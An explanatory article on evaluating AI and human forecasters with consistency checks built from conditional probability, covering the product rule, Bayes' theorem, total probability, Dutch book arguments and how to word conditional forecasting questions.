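# Testing AI forecasters with conditional questions and Bayes' theorem

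## Conditional probability and the rules a forecaster's answers must obey

A forecaster is any system, human or machine, that answers a yes/no question about the future with a probability between 0 and 1. A prediction market is a forecaster because the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens serves as the market's probability for that event. People who post estimates on websites such as Metaculus are also forecasters. Since 2022, researchers have asked the same sort of question of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

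The usual way to grade a forecaster is to wait and see whether the event happens. This works for questions about next week but badly for the long-range questions that planners care about. Graders can instead ask a model about past events, but *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) points out two problems with this. Outsiders often don't know what text a model was trained on, so the model may have already read the outcome. Some kinds of question also have no suitable past cases, as with questions about pandemics before 2020.

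A tester can evaluate a forecaster before any outcomes are known. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning a presidential election and the Republicans 60% in the same race. These forecasts can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%. A tester can look for such inconsistencies by asking several linked questions and checking whether the answers fit together. Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, are one good source of linked questions. Using them takes a little probability theory.

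### Unconditional, joint and conditional probabilities

Paleka and colleagues give each forecasting question a title, a body with detailed resolution criteria (the conditions under which the answer counts as yes) and a resolution date. On that date, the question resolves to yes or no.

A forecaster is asked two questions about an invented country. The first is whether the finance minister will leave office by 30 June (event E). The second is whether the government will call an early election by 31 December (event H). The forecaster's answer to the second question, F(H), is an unconditional probability, so it covers an early election with or without the minister's departure.

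The joint forecast, F(H and E), is the probability that both events happen. The conditional forecast, F(H|E), which one reads as "F of H given E", is the probability of the early election on the stipulation that the minister leaves. In that role E is hypothetical evidence. The question asks the forecaster to take E as having happened, whether or not it ever will. (Supposing an event and learning of it are different things, a complication for whoever writes the questions.)

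People easily confuse the joint and conditional questions because both mention the same two events. Futures in which the minister stays count as a no for the joint question but are left out of the conditional one.

Now suppose that a forecaster, asked six separate questions, returns these answers:

- F(E) = 0.30, for the minister leaving by 30 June
- F(H) = 0.35, for an early election by 31 December
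- F(H and E) = 0.28, for both
- F(H|E) = 0.60, for an early election, supposing that the minister leaves
- F(H|not E) = 0.20, for an early election, supposing that the minister stays
- F(E|H) = 0.50, for the minister having left, supposing an early election

Each answer looks reasonable on its own. The forecaster sensibly gives an early election a higher probability if a minister leaves, and its joint answer is smaller than both F(E) and F(H), as it has to be.

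### The product rule, Bayes' theorem and the law of total probability

Picture 100 equally likely ways for the year to go. If the minister leaves in 30 of them, and the government calls an early election in 60% of those 30, then both things happen in 18. That is the product rule. With P for probabilities that do fit together, as opposed to the forecaster's F, it reads:

P(H and E) = P(E) × P(H|E)

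Bayes' theorem follows in two lines. "H and E" is the same event as "E and H", so the product rule yields two expressions for one number:

P(E) × P(H|E) = P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E|H)

Drop the middle term and divide both sides by P(E):

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

People mostly use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence from the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. For testing a forecaster, the form without division is more convenient. The tester checks whether F(E) × F(H|E) equals F(H) × F(E|H), where F is the probability the forecaster gives. This Bayes inversion check doesn't require asking for the probability that E and H are both true.

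The law of total probability needs one further fact, that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. An early election comes either with the minister's departure or without it, never both, so P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E). Apply the product rule to each part, and write 1 − P(E) for the probability that the minister stays:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + (1 − P(E)) × P(H|not E)

The unconditional probability is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it always falls within the range between them, and the weights determine where.

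All that remains is subtraction. For total probability the right-hand side is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32. The forecaster's answer for H was 0.35, so the gap is 0.03. For Bayes inversion the two sides are 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 and 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175, a gap of 0.005. Both rules nearly hold. For the product rule the two sides are 0.18 and 0.28, and a gap of 0.10 on numbers this small is a clear failure. (Turning gaps into scores takes more care than this, and comes later.)

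The minister leaves in 30 of the 100 futures. A joint answer of 0.28 means that an early election happens in 28 of those 30, or 93%. But when asked directly for the probability of an early election if the minister leaves, the forecaster gave 60%.

The product rule alone can't show which answer is wrong, since changing any of its three numbers would restore it. The other two rules help. Raising F(H|E) to 0.93 satisfies the product rule, but total probability then gives 0.42 against 0.35, and Bayes inversion gives 0.28 against 0.175. Raising F(E) instead creates the same mismatch in Bayes inversion. Lowering the joint answer to 0.18 satisfies the product rule without affecting the other two. This suggests that the joint answer is the wrong one, but the only evidence is that the other five answers roughly agree with each other, and they could all be wrong.

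Checking a forecaster against the product rule is informative only because the forecaster answers the conditional question separately, and nobody computes F(H|E) by dividing the other two answers. Under Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms, which nearly all advanced textbooks follow, the rule can't fail, because P(H|E) is defined as the ratio of P(H and E) to P(E). But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls it debatable whether the ratio defines conditional probability or constrains it, and Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, argues for treating the product rule as a substantive axiom. A tester has to side with Gillies, because a forecaster's separate answers can break the rule.

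The ratio is also undefined when P(E) is zero. If a forecaster gives 0 for E and 0 for both events together, any conditional answer satisfies the product rule, because zero times anything is zero. The rule therefore does not constrain answers conditional on events the forecaster rules out, and it only weakly constrains those conditional on events the forecaster nearly rules out.

### Called-off bets and the sure win

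The picture of 100 futures is one justification for the rules. An older one, based on betting money, also gives an exact definition of a conditional forecast. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at it independently in the late 1920s, and Gillies bases his account on the version in de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937).

A probability can be read as a price. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.30 should be willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. In Gillies's set-up, the forecaster names the price first, and the other party then chooses the size of the bet and whether to buy or sell. A forecaster who knew he would be the buyer would name a low price, and one who knew he would be the seller would name a high one. A forecaster who could end up as either does best to name what he thinks the ticket is worth.

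A conditional forecast is then the price of a bet on H that is called off, with all stakes returned, if E does not happen. Ramsey remarked that such bets were common in the eighteenth century. Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* describes how de Finetti built a three-valued logic on them, in which a conditional bet is won if both events happen, lost if E happens without H, and called off if E does not happen. Paleka and colleagues use the same three outcomes for conditional forecasting questions, which can resolve to yes, no or "None". In the example, F(H|E) = 0.60 means a price of 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the minister leaves and the government calls an early election, and is refunded if the minister stays.

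Suppose a bettor who knows nothing about the country's politics uses three of the six answers to make three trades at the forecaster's prices. She sells a $1 ticket on both events for 28 cents and buys the called-off ticket for 60 cents. She also buys a ticket that pays 60 cents if the minister leaves, which costs 18 cents at the forecaster's price of 30 cents per dollar of payout.

| Bettor's gain or loss ($) | Minister leaves, early election | Minister leaves, no early election | Minister stays |
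|---|---|---|---|
| Sells ticket on both events | −0.72 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Buys called-off ticket | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| Buys ticket on the minister leaving | +0.42 | +0.42 | −0.18 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

She makes 10 cents whatever happens. The third trade pays 60 cents, the price of the called-off ticket, exactly when that ticket stays in force. She has therefore paid 18 cents for the equivalent of a ticket on both events, and she has sold the same ticket for 28. Her sure gain is the gap from the subtraction, the joint answer minus the product of the other two. If the joint answer had been too low, she would have reversed every trade. Gillies shows that if the gap is zero, no choice of stakes can guarantee her a profit.

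A set of bets like this one is a Dutch book, and de Finetti called a set of probabilities coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. In general, prices are coherent exactly when they obey the axioms of probability, including the product rule. *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who assigns 0.75 to a proposition and 0.30 to its negation. He will pay $75 and $30 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $100, so he is certain to lose $5. The negation check tests for this error.

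The most defensible reading of the sure loss is that it exposes a fault in the forecaster's probabilities, taken together with the rule that a bet is fair when its expected value is zero. Each trade looks fair by the forecaster's own numbers, but together they can't be fair because they guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* is fairly critical of the simpler reading, that incoherence is bad because it costs money. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker, and a bookmaker who took the other side of every trade would give her a sure gain. Two bets can also be acceptable separately but not together: a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk either of two $2 bets, but never both.

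That is enough for testing a forecaster. Most of the objections concern how a person should bet their own money, and a language model that returns six probabilities has no money at stake. The tester only needs to know that the six probabilities can't all belong to one consistent view of the future, which the 10-cent loss proves.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The proof has no converse, because coherent answers can still be poor forecasts. Changing three of the six answers, so that F(H and E) is 0.18, F(H) is 0.32 and F(E|H) is 0.5625, makes the set pass all three checks exactly. It would still be a poor forecast if the minister had already written her resignation letter. Coherence restricts how the answers combine but allows a wide range of answers, which is how Gillies explains the English title of de Finetti's paper, "Foresight: Its Logical Laws, Its Subjective Sources". A person could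 even become less confident that the next raven will be black after seeing a hundred black ones, without breaking any rule of probability.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that takes a model's answers to linked questions, adjusts them to be consistent with one another, and returns the adjusted answer. When they used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the model, the adjusted answers became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. When they compared different forecasters, they found that the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate, though they attributed part of this to better models being better at both.

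The easiest way for a forecaster to look consistent is to answer 0.5 to every question. Paleka and colleagues note that this passes the negation and total-probability checks, and it also passes Bayes inversion, since both sides equal 0.25. It fails the product rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 but the joint answer is 0.5.

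## Choosing which probability rule to test

A forecaster can satisfy one probability rule and violate another, so a tester's findings depend on which rule she picks. She can choose from four conditional checks. The benchmark of Paleka and colleagues contains three: the product rule (COND), its extension to three events (CONDCOND) and the law of total probability (EXPEVIDENCE). The fourth, Bayes inversion, comes from an earlier paper that shares two of their authors, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023).

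Each check needs a question tuple, the set of linked questions whose answers the tester compares.

### Four checks and the errors they catch

The product-rule check has the smallest tuple. The tester asks for the probability of E, of H given E, and of both, and checks whether

F(E) × F(H|E) = F(H and E)

This check is useful when a tester suspects that a forecaster confuses joint and conditional questions. Suppose the forecaster in the finance minister example reads the conditional question as a question about both events and answers 0.18 to both questions. The left side is 0.30 × 0.18 = 0.054, and the right side is 0.18. Anyone who makes this mistake fails the check, unless they are certain of E or think the two events can't both happen.

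The tuple leaves out F(H), so a forecaster could answer 0.30, 0.60 and 0.18, which passes exactly, and still give an early election an impossible overall probability of 0.95. The first three answers imply a 12% chance that the minister leaves and no early election follows, so F(H) can't exceed 0.88. The check is also weak for unlikely conditions. If the minister has a 5% chance of leaving, an error of 0.40 in the conditional forecast changes the left side by only 0.02.

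The three-step check adds an event in the middle. Let G be the governing coalition breaking up by 30 September, after the minister's departure and before the election. The tester asks for E, for G given E, for H given both E and G, and for all three together:

F(E) × F(G|E) × F(H|E and G) = F(E and G and H)

The chain rule is the check for scenarios that combine several developments. Small errors compound, so if a forecaster overstates each of the three factors by a tenth, the product comes out a third too high. But errors in opposite directions can cancel. The chains 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 and 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50 both give 0.12, so a forecaster that swaps its two conditional forecasts still passes. Adding a fifth question, F(E and G), splits the chain into two ordinary product-rule checks, which catch the swap and show which step is at fault.

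The total-probability check drops the joint question and asks for H, for E, for H given E and for H given not E:

F(H) = F(E) × F(H|E) + (1 − F(E)) × F(H|not E)

(In the benchmark's own tables, P is the condition in COND but the event to forecast in EXPEVIDENCE.) Some failures are obvious. For example, a forecaster might rate an early election more likely whenever the question supposes anything, and answer 0.60 if the minister leaves, 0.45 if the minister stays, and 0.35 overall. No value of F(E) can make those numbers consistent, because the overall probability must lie between the other two.

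The check is a weak test of F(E) when the two conditional forecasts are close, because an error in F(E) changes the right-hand side by the size of the error times the difference between those forecasts. With conditional forecasts of 0.60 and 0.20, an error of 0.10 in F(E) shifts the total by 0.04, but with 0.36 and 0.34 it shifts the total by only 0.002. One of the example tuples from Paleka and colleagues pairs the space industry's revenue passing $1 trillion a year with the Democrats winning the House of Representatives. A sensible forecaster might give nearly the same answer whoever wins the House, in which case the check mostly tests whether the forecaster answers the space question the same way three times.

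*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) deals with this by filtering its questions. They concern records in the prompt, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, so Potash can calculate the true probabilities. He keeps only questions whose true probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and whose conditional probabilities differ by at least 0.10 to 0.15. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real forecasting questions, so the tester has to judge for herself which events are related.

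The Bayes inversion check asks for E, for H, for H given E and for E given H:

F(E) × F(H|E) = F(H) × F(E|H)

Bayes' theorem is the only one of the four rules that can expose a forecaster who confuses the probability of H given E with the probability of E given H. If the forecaster gives the same number to both conditional questions, the gap is that number times the difference between F(E) and F(H). With F(E) = 0.30, F(H) = 0.35 and 0.60 for both conditional questions, the gap is only 0.03. If F(H) were 0.70, it would be 0.24. A tester looking for this confusion should therefore pair a likely event with an unlikely one.

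Incoherent answers can satisfy Bayes inversion exactly. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.80 for E, 0.70 for H, 0.35 for H given E and 0.40 for E given H. The answers pass because 0.80 × 0.35 and 0.70 × 0.40 both equal 0.28. But if E happens in 80 of 100 futures and H in 70, both must happen in at least 50, and these answers imply that both happen in only 28. The equation fixes only the ratio of the two conditional forecasts, so a forecaster can multiply both by the same factor and still pass. The other three equations don't have this weakness, because any answers that satisfy one of them match some possible set of futures.

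### Forecasters that pass without responding to evidence

A forecaster that gives the same probability p to every question always passes total probability, because p × p + (1 − p) × p = p, and Bayes inversion, because p × p = p × p. It passes the negation check only at p = 0.5. The product rule requires p × p = p, which holds only at 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, the gap is wider on the three-step check than on the product rule, 0.125 against 0.50.

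That makes the product rule the best one for catching constant answers, though it is weaker for very small or very large p. A forecaster that answers 2% to every question has a product-rule gap of about 0.02, which a tester could easily attribute to rounding. A question set made up mostly of unlikely events is therefore a weak test of this forecaster.

A constant forecaster, which gives every question the same probability p, passes the total probability test partly because the benchmark never asks for the probability of not E and uses 1 − F(E) instead. Potash asks separately for the probability of every possible state of the unknown, so an item takes five questions with two states and seven with three. With two states, the right-hand side for a constant forecaster is then 2p², which equals p only at 0 and 0.5. With three states it is 3p², which equals p only at 0 and one third. This stricter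 test is worth the one extra question per item.

A forecaster that ignores conditions is harder to catch. Its forecasts for single events vary and may be quite good, but adding "supposing that the minister leaves" does not change its answer, so F(H|E) and F(H|not E) both equal F(H), and F(E|H) equals F(E). Total probability becomes F(E) × F(H) + (1 − F(E)) × F(H) = F(H), and Bayes inversion becomes F(E) × F(H) = F(H) × F(E), both of which are always true. The product rule becomes F(E) × F(H) = F(H and E). With the example's numbers, the left side is 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105, so a joint forecast of 0.28 fails. But if the forecaster calculates its joint forecasts by multiplying F(E) by F(H), it answers 0.105 and passes.

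This last forecaster passes every check in this section, including the three-step one if it multiplies there too. Its answers describe a possible world in which all events are independent, so no coherence check can fail it. Coherent answers can be poor forecasts, as the previous section showed, and *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) states this as a general result.

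A tester who reports only a good total-probability or Bayes inversion score may be rewarding a forecaster that never responds to evidence. She can check for this without asking more questions, by also reporting the difference between F(H|E) and F(H|not E), which she already has from the total-probability tuple. In the example, the difference is 0.40. If it is close to zero over fifty pairs of events that any informed reader would call related, the forecaster is ignoring the conditions. This check depends on the tester's opinion of which events are related, so it isn't a coherence test, but the coherence scores are hard to interpret without it.

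| Check | Questions | Catches | Misses | Same p to everything | Ignores the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 3 | Joint and conditional questions mixed up | Any error in F(H) | Fails, except at 0 or 1 | Passes only if it multiplies for the joint forecast |
| Three-step | 4 | Errors that build up along a scenario | Errors that cancel along the chain | Fails, except at 0 or 1 | Passes only if it multiplies for the joint forecast |
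| Total probability | 4 | F(H) outside the range of the conditional forecasts | Errors in F(E) when the conditional forecasts are close | Passes | Passes |
| Bayes inversion | 4 | H given E mixed up with E given H | Joint errors, and conditional forecasts off by the same factor | Passes | Passes |

### Whether the product rule covers Bayes' theorem

Paleka and colleagues left Bayes inversion out of their benchmark. Their reason, given in one sentence of an appendix, is that the product-rule, three-step and total-probability checks already cover conditional probabilities.

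One argument against testing Bayes' theorem separately is that a forecaster satisfies it automatically if it satisfies the product rule in both orders, against the same joint forecast.

But the benchmark's product-rule tuple conditions in only one order. It contains E, H given E, and both, but not E given H. The total-probability tuple also omits E given H, and the three-step tuple conditions only forwards along its chain. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.30 for E, 0.32 for H, 0.60 for H given E, 0.20 for H given not E and 0.18 for both E and H. These answers satisfy the product rule and total probability exactly, and they imply that the probability of E given H is 0.18 / 0.32, or about 0.56. If the tester asked for that probability directly, the forecaster might say 0.90. The Bayes inversion gap would then be 0.90 × 0.32 − 0.18 = 0.108, and neither of the other checks would detect it.

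The claim therefore holds for probabilities, where the other numbers determine F(E|H), but not for a forecaster that answers each question separately. Even when the product rule is tested in both orders, the Bayes inversion gap can exceed the tester's tolerance. If the tester allows gaps of up to 0.04, a forecaster could pass in each order and still have a Bayes inversion gap of 0.08, provided its joint forecast lies between the two products.

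The omission matters a good deal for a model whose job is to reason from evidence back to causes, because the benchmark's tuples leave out the questions that model has to answer. It matters less if the tester only wants to know whether a model handles conditional questions in general.

### The Bayes check of Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr

Fluri and colleagues provide a design to copy for the missing check. They wrote 51 tuples of four questions each, some by hand and some by prompting GPT-4 for similar ones, about events due to resolve between 2024 and 2050. In one tuple, A is the Republican Party winning the 2024 presidential election and B is the party winning the popular vote. The four questions ask for the probabilities of A, B, B given A, and A given B. None asks for the probability of both A and B.

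They put each question to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in a prompt of its own, after one worked example in which an assistant weighs both sides of a question about China's carbon emissions before settling on 0.9. They repeated every question three times with the models' randomness setting at zero and six times at a higher setting, and took the median answer. They then compared F(A) × F(B|A) with F(B) × F(A|B) and scored the square root of the gap. A score above 0.2, meaning a gap above 0.04, counted as a strong violation. (Both models did badly, and Bayes' rule was the one check of four on which GPT-4 was not clearly better than its predecessor.)

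Fluri and colleagues wanted pairs of events that were neither independent nor linked by an obvious cause, so that both conditional questions would resemble something the model might have seen before. In the minister example, "If the government calls an early election by December, will the minister have left by June?" is a legitimate question, but a model might fail it because it is odd. Conditional questions about the popular vote and the presidency sound natural in either direction. Avoiding pairs with an obvious causal link excludes much of what planners ask about, since they often want to know what will follow if some cause occurs.

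The election pair also has the weakness described earlier. The two conditional probabilities should differ, because a Republican who wins the popular vote is very likely to win the presidency too, whereas a Republican can win the presidency and lose the popular vote, as Donald Trump did in 2016. A model that answered 0.9 to both conditional questions would miss this difference, but if its forecasts for A and B were within 0.04 of each other, the gap would be at most 0.036 and the tuple would not count as a strong violation. Anyone reusing the design should include pairs with quite different unconditional probabilities, such as a party winning the presidency and the same party winning a particular state it usually loses.

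### Which checks to combine

Running the product-rule, total-probability and Bayes inversion checks separately on one pair of events takes 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 questions. Because the checks share questions, running them together takes only six, the ones answered in the minister example.

| Purpose | Questions to ask | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Quick screen of many models | E, H given E, both | 3 |
| Forecasts under alternative scenarios | E, H, H given E, H given not E, both | 5 |
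| Reasoning from evidence back to causes | E, H, H given E, E given H, both | 5 |
| Chains of events | E, G given E, both E and G, H given E and G, all three | 5 |
| Finding which answer is at fault | E, H, both, H given E, H given not E, E given H | 6 |

The product rule is the right choice for a quick screen, because it needs the fewest questions and constant forecasters fail it. In the benchmark, product-rule scores also tracked the models' accuracy more closely than total-probability scores did, usually by a wide margin. In the next two rows, the joint question increases the tuple from four questions to five, but it is worth including because without it a forecaster passes just by ignoring the condition. In the third row, the joint question also allows the product rule to be tested in both orders, which closes the gap in the benchmark's coverage of Bayes' theorem.

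Two more questions should come before any of these, one asking about not H and one rewording H. A forecaster that gives an early election 0.35 in one wording and 0.50 in another will fail conditional checks for reasons unrelated to conditions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of whether language models can do Bayesian inference from a prompt, similarly tests basic coherence before comparing a model's answers with an ideal reasoner's, on the grounds that inconsistent answers can't sensibly be read as updated beliefs.

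A tester with five or six answers can also check them all at once. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) list every outcome the questions can distinguish (four for E and H). They then use a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to search for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.40 to a stock's next-day return landing in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. Splitting a dollar equally over three bets guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents.

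Their questions include no conditional forecasts, but the same calculation can treat a conditional forecast as a called-off bet. The program would then reject the four answers that passed Bayes inversion despite implying an impossible overlap. However, the score can never fall as the tester adds questions, so scores from tuples of different sizes are not comparable. Joint questions in particular tend to raise the score. For two stocks, adding questions about both together raised the guaranteed profit by an average of 0.24 cents per dollar, more than the 0.21 cents that the same model's answers yielded in the basic test on single stocks.

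Repeating each question multiplies the number of model calls. The Bayes check of Fluri and colleagues asks six questions three times each, which comes to 18 calls for every pair of events, or 1,800 for a hundred pairs. Having a model write the questions adds more calls. Paleka and colleagues estimate that applying all ten of their checks to one question takes 49 calls, and by their formula 28 of those produce the linked questions. The expense is rarely an obstacle. Potash sent at least 1,590 prompts to each of seven current models, for between about $1 and $70 per model.

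## Writing questions that stipulate a hypothetical event

Most of the work in a conditional check goes into wording the questions, because a probability rule applies to a forecaster's answers only if every question in the tuple is about the same E and the same H. If the joint question has a different deadline from the conditional question, a coherent forecaster can fail the check, and the tester may wrongly blame the forecaster.

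### From two base questions to a full tuple

Paleka and colleagues automated the whole process, and a tester writing questions by hand can follow the same steps. They started with base questions, each about a single event. Some came from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, a site where people trade on questions, and language models wrote the rest from news articles or lists of topics. A fault in a base question spreads to every question built on it, so they had gpt-4o, an OpenAI model, check that each title matched its body, that the criteria were clear and that the question concerned real events. Of more than 500 questions collected from the two sites, 242 passed.

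Machine-written base questions can now be quite good. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that 3.9% of its generated questions would have to be annulled (withdrawn without a yes or no), compared with about 8% at Metaculus. Even at 3.9%, about 8% of question pairs would contain at least one question that had to be annulled. The estimate doesn't cover conditional questions, which the paper leaves for future work.

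Pairing questions at random produces conditional questions of little interest, such as Paleka and colleagues' example of SpaceX's value in 2030 given Sri Lanka's rice production in 2040. To avoid this, they had a language model explain why anyone might care about each combination, then score it from 0 to 10. The model scored up to 2,000 candidate pairs, and they kept the top 200 for each check. In the prompt's examples, Donald Trump winning the 2024 election pairs well with US growth above 3.5% in 2025, and badly with a new men's deadlift record.

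This score measures whether somebody would ask about the pair, which is slightly different from how far E should move the forecast for H. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure the latter in *Conditional trees*. It interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views on AI risk. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which the researchers used to calculate how informative each question was. A tester could do something similar with a language model in place of the experts, but it shouldn't be the model she is testing, because she would then be choosing pairs by the answers she is about to score.

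She can now write the joint and conditional versions. For the finance minister example, the six questions could read as follows.

| Question | Wording | Void if |
|---|---|---|
| E | Will the finance minister leave office on or before 30 June? | Never |
| H | Will the government call an early election on or before 31 December? | Never |
| Both | Will both of these happen: (a) the finance minister leaves office on or before 30 June, and (b) the government calls an early election on or before 31 December? | Never |
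| H given E | Suppose that the finance minister leaves office on or before 30 June. Will the government call an early election on or before 31 December? | The minister does not leave by 30 June |
| H given not E | Suppose that the finance minister does not leave office on or before 30 June. Will the government call an early election on or before 31 December? | The minister leaves by 30 June |
| E given H | Suppose it turns out that the government calls an early election on or before 31 December. Will the finance minister have left office on or before 30 June? | The government calls no early election by 31 December |

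The body of each question repeats the full criteria for every event it mentions, because the forecaster sees each question on its own and can't look up a missing detail in another. The criteria specify who counts as the finance minister, what counts as leaving, what counts as calling an election, and which official source will be used to resolve the question.

Paleka and colleagues ask their forecasters for the probability of a question "resolving YES". A conditional question resolves YES only if both events happen, and it is void if the condition is not met. A model that takes the instruction literally should therefore answer with the joint probability, and would look as if it had confused the conditional question with the joint one. The fix is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the forecaster to give the probability of YES assuming the question is not void.

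Paleka and colleagues calculated the dates by rule, for example by taking the later of the two base questions' dates, and used gpt-4o only for the wording. This is sensible because a program can reliably pick the later of two dates. The base questions should also be unconditional, because conditioning on a question that is itself conditional gives "P given (Q given R)", which, as they point out, has no basis in probability theory.

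### Making the criteria match

The published tuple on the space industry and the House election has four titles:

- H: whether the global space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027
- E: whether the Democratic Party will gain a majority in the US House of Representatives after the 2026 midterm elections
- H given E: the words "Given the Democratic Party gains a majority", followed by the rest of E and then H
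- H given not E: the words "Conditional on the Democratic Party failing to gain a majority", followed by the same

The titles are mostly well written. They use the same words for H in three places, and the last condition is the exact opposite of the one before it. Their only flaw is that one condition opens with "Given" and the other with "Conditional on", a difference in wording unrelated to their difference in meaning.

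The body of the question is the harder part to write. It has to specify whose estimate of space revenue counts, whether a figure for 2027 published in 2028 is in time, and whether a party gains its majority on election night or when the new House first sits. If the body for E and the body for H given E differ on any of these points, the questions are about different events. Paleka and colleagues say that making the criteria match the composite event is not straightforward, and that in 2024 only the newest language models could do it.

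They considered a simpler design that pastes the two original questions and their criteria into the body and then states how to combine them. They rejected it partly because an unnatural format might make a model behave differently, and partly because they wanted a design that later checks could extend beyond simple logical operations. For a tester with a few dozen tuples, pasting is probably safer because it keeps the wording of the criteria unchanged. She can find out whether the format matters by writing twenty tuples both ways and comparing the gaps.

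People make these mistakes too. Metaculus' *Introducing conditional pairs* presents a "parent" question, whether Bing has a 5% market share by March 2024, and a "child" question, whether Alphabet's market value is below $1 trillion by 2025. A post announcing the feature on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B’) With New Conditional Pairs*, describes the opposite condition as Bing's share being "not more than 5% in March, 2024". If Bing had reached 6% in January and fallen to 4% by March, both conditions would have been met. The full criteria presumably resolve this, but a model that sees only the short wording would have to guess.

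In the last step of the pipeline, another call to gpt-4o rejected tuples that did not fit their intended form, such as a supposed negation whose criteria did not negate the original. One check requires that Q follow from P. Under its published prompt, "Asia has at least 3 billion residents" does not follow from "half the world's population lives in Asia by 2050", because the inference assumes a figure for the world's population. Since gpt-4o was checking its own writing, it may have missed some of its own mistakes. A different model or a person would be a better judge.

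### What "given E" can mean

Well-matched criteria don't help if the forecaster and the tester understand the condition differently. The most common difference is that one treats E as evidence and the other treats it as something that somebody brings about. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) uses the standard causal terms for this distinction. An observational conditional probability describes how variables occur together naturally, and an interventional one describes the result of fixing one of them from outside. The two probabilities can differ when a third factor influences both variables.

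In Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation*, traders would think a person much more likely to be charming and good-looking if that person reads Dynomight's blog, though reading it makes nobody charming. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a market puts the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States, given that Hillary Clinton is elected, at one third. But whether Kim Jong-un is still in power in North Korea affects both the election and the chance of an attack, so the figure doesn't help anyone decide how to vote.

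In the minister example, suppose that a scandal makes both the departure and the early election more likely, and that the departure itself changes nothing. The government still calls an early election in 60% of the futures in which the minister leaves. But if the prime minister sacked the minister on a whim, the probability of an early election would stay at its overall value, 0.32 in the coherent version of the numbers. A forecaster that takes the question in this second way answers 0.32, and the product rule compares 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.096 with a joint forecast of 0.18. It fails the check without making any mistake about the world. (It would pass total probability, as any forecaster that ignores the condition does.)

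The rules hold for the observational reading, so questions should be worded to elicit that reading. "Suppose that the finance minister leaves office, for whatever reason" does this, while "If the prime minister dismisses the finance minister" describes a narrower event. The wording matters more when pairs are filtered for relevance, since a pair often looks relevant because E might cause H. Planners who want to know what a policy would do need the interventional answer, which no set of ordinary conditional questions will give. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay about choosing policies by conditional markets, says that ways to extract causal answers from markets exist but are painful.

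The order of events also causes trouble. The condition in the Sri Lanka question is irrelevant, and it also falls ten years after the event to forecast. The probability is still well defined. Among futures in which rice production has grown 40% by 2040, it is the share in which SpaceX reached the stated value by 2030. But "if" suggests that the condition comes first, so a model may ignore the condition on the grounds that a later event can't affect an earlier one. The Bayes inversion check can hardly avoid such questions, because one of its two conditional questions usually conditions on the later event. The phrase "suppose it turns out that" helps, because it presents E as something we learn.

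Overlapping time windows can make a conditional question ambiguous, which is easy to miss. If the minister has until 30 June to leave and the government has until 31 December to call an early election, the government may call the election first. Suppose the minister leaves in 30 of 100 possible futures, and both events happen in 18 of those, with the election called first in 6. A forecaster that takes "if the minister leaves, will the government call an early election?" to mean afterwards counts only the other 12 and answers 12/30 = 0.40. The product rule then gives 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, which doesn't match the joint probability of 0.18. Adding "in either order" to the joint and conditional questions removes the ambiguity.

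A condition can also be settled before a model is tested on it. Americans elect their new House on 3 November 2026, and once the result is clear, the space-industry tuple no longer tests conditional forecasting, because F(E) should be close to 0 or 1 and one of the two branches supposes something known to be false. A model with web search will find the result, but a model without search whose training text ends before the election will still treat it as undecided, so the same tuple tests the two models differently. For their questions about 2028, Paleka and colleagues gave the question-writing model a creation date of 1 October 2024 so that it would not ask about events already settled by then. In one question, the Swiss referendum on joining the European Union has to take place between that date and 1 January 2028.

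The forecaster also needs a date, which should be the same for the whole tuple. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable environments for testing and training forecasting models, includes a forecast date and instructions to treat it as today and use only what was known by then. That is good practice for ordinary questions, but a model could reasonably think it should ignore a hypothetical event, since nobody knows about the event on the forecast date. The tester should add that the stipulated event is an exception.

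A forecaster may not fully accept a very unlikely condition as given. If E has a 5% chance, the model may discount its answer for that and give the joint forecast of 0.03 instead of the conditional forecast of 0.60. The product rule is a weak check when E is this unlikely, so these tuples hide errors more often than they create them. Potash's limits of 0.1 and 0.9 are sensible for the probability of E.

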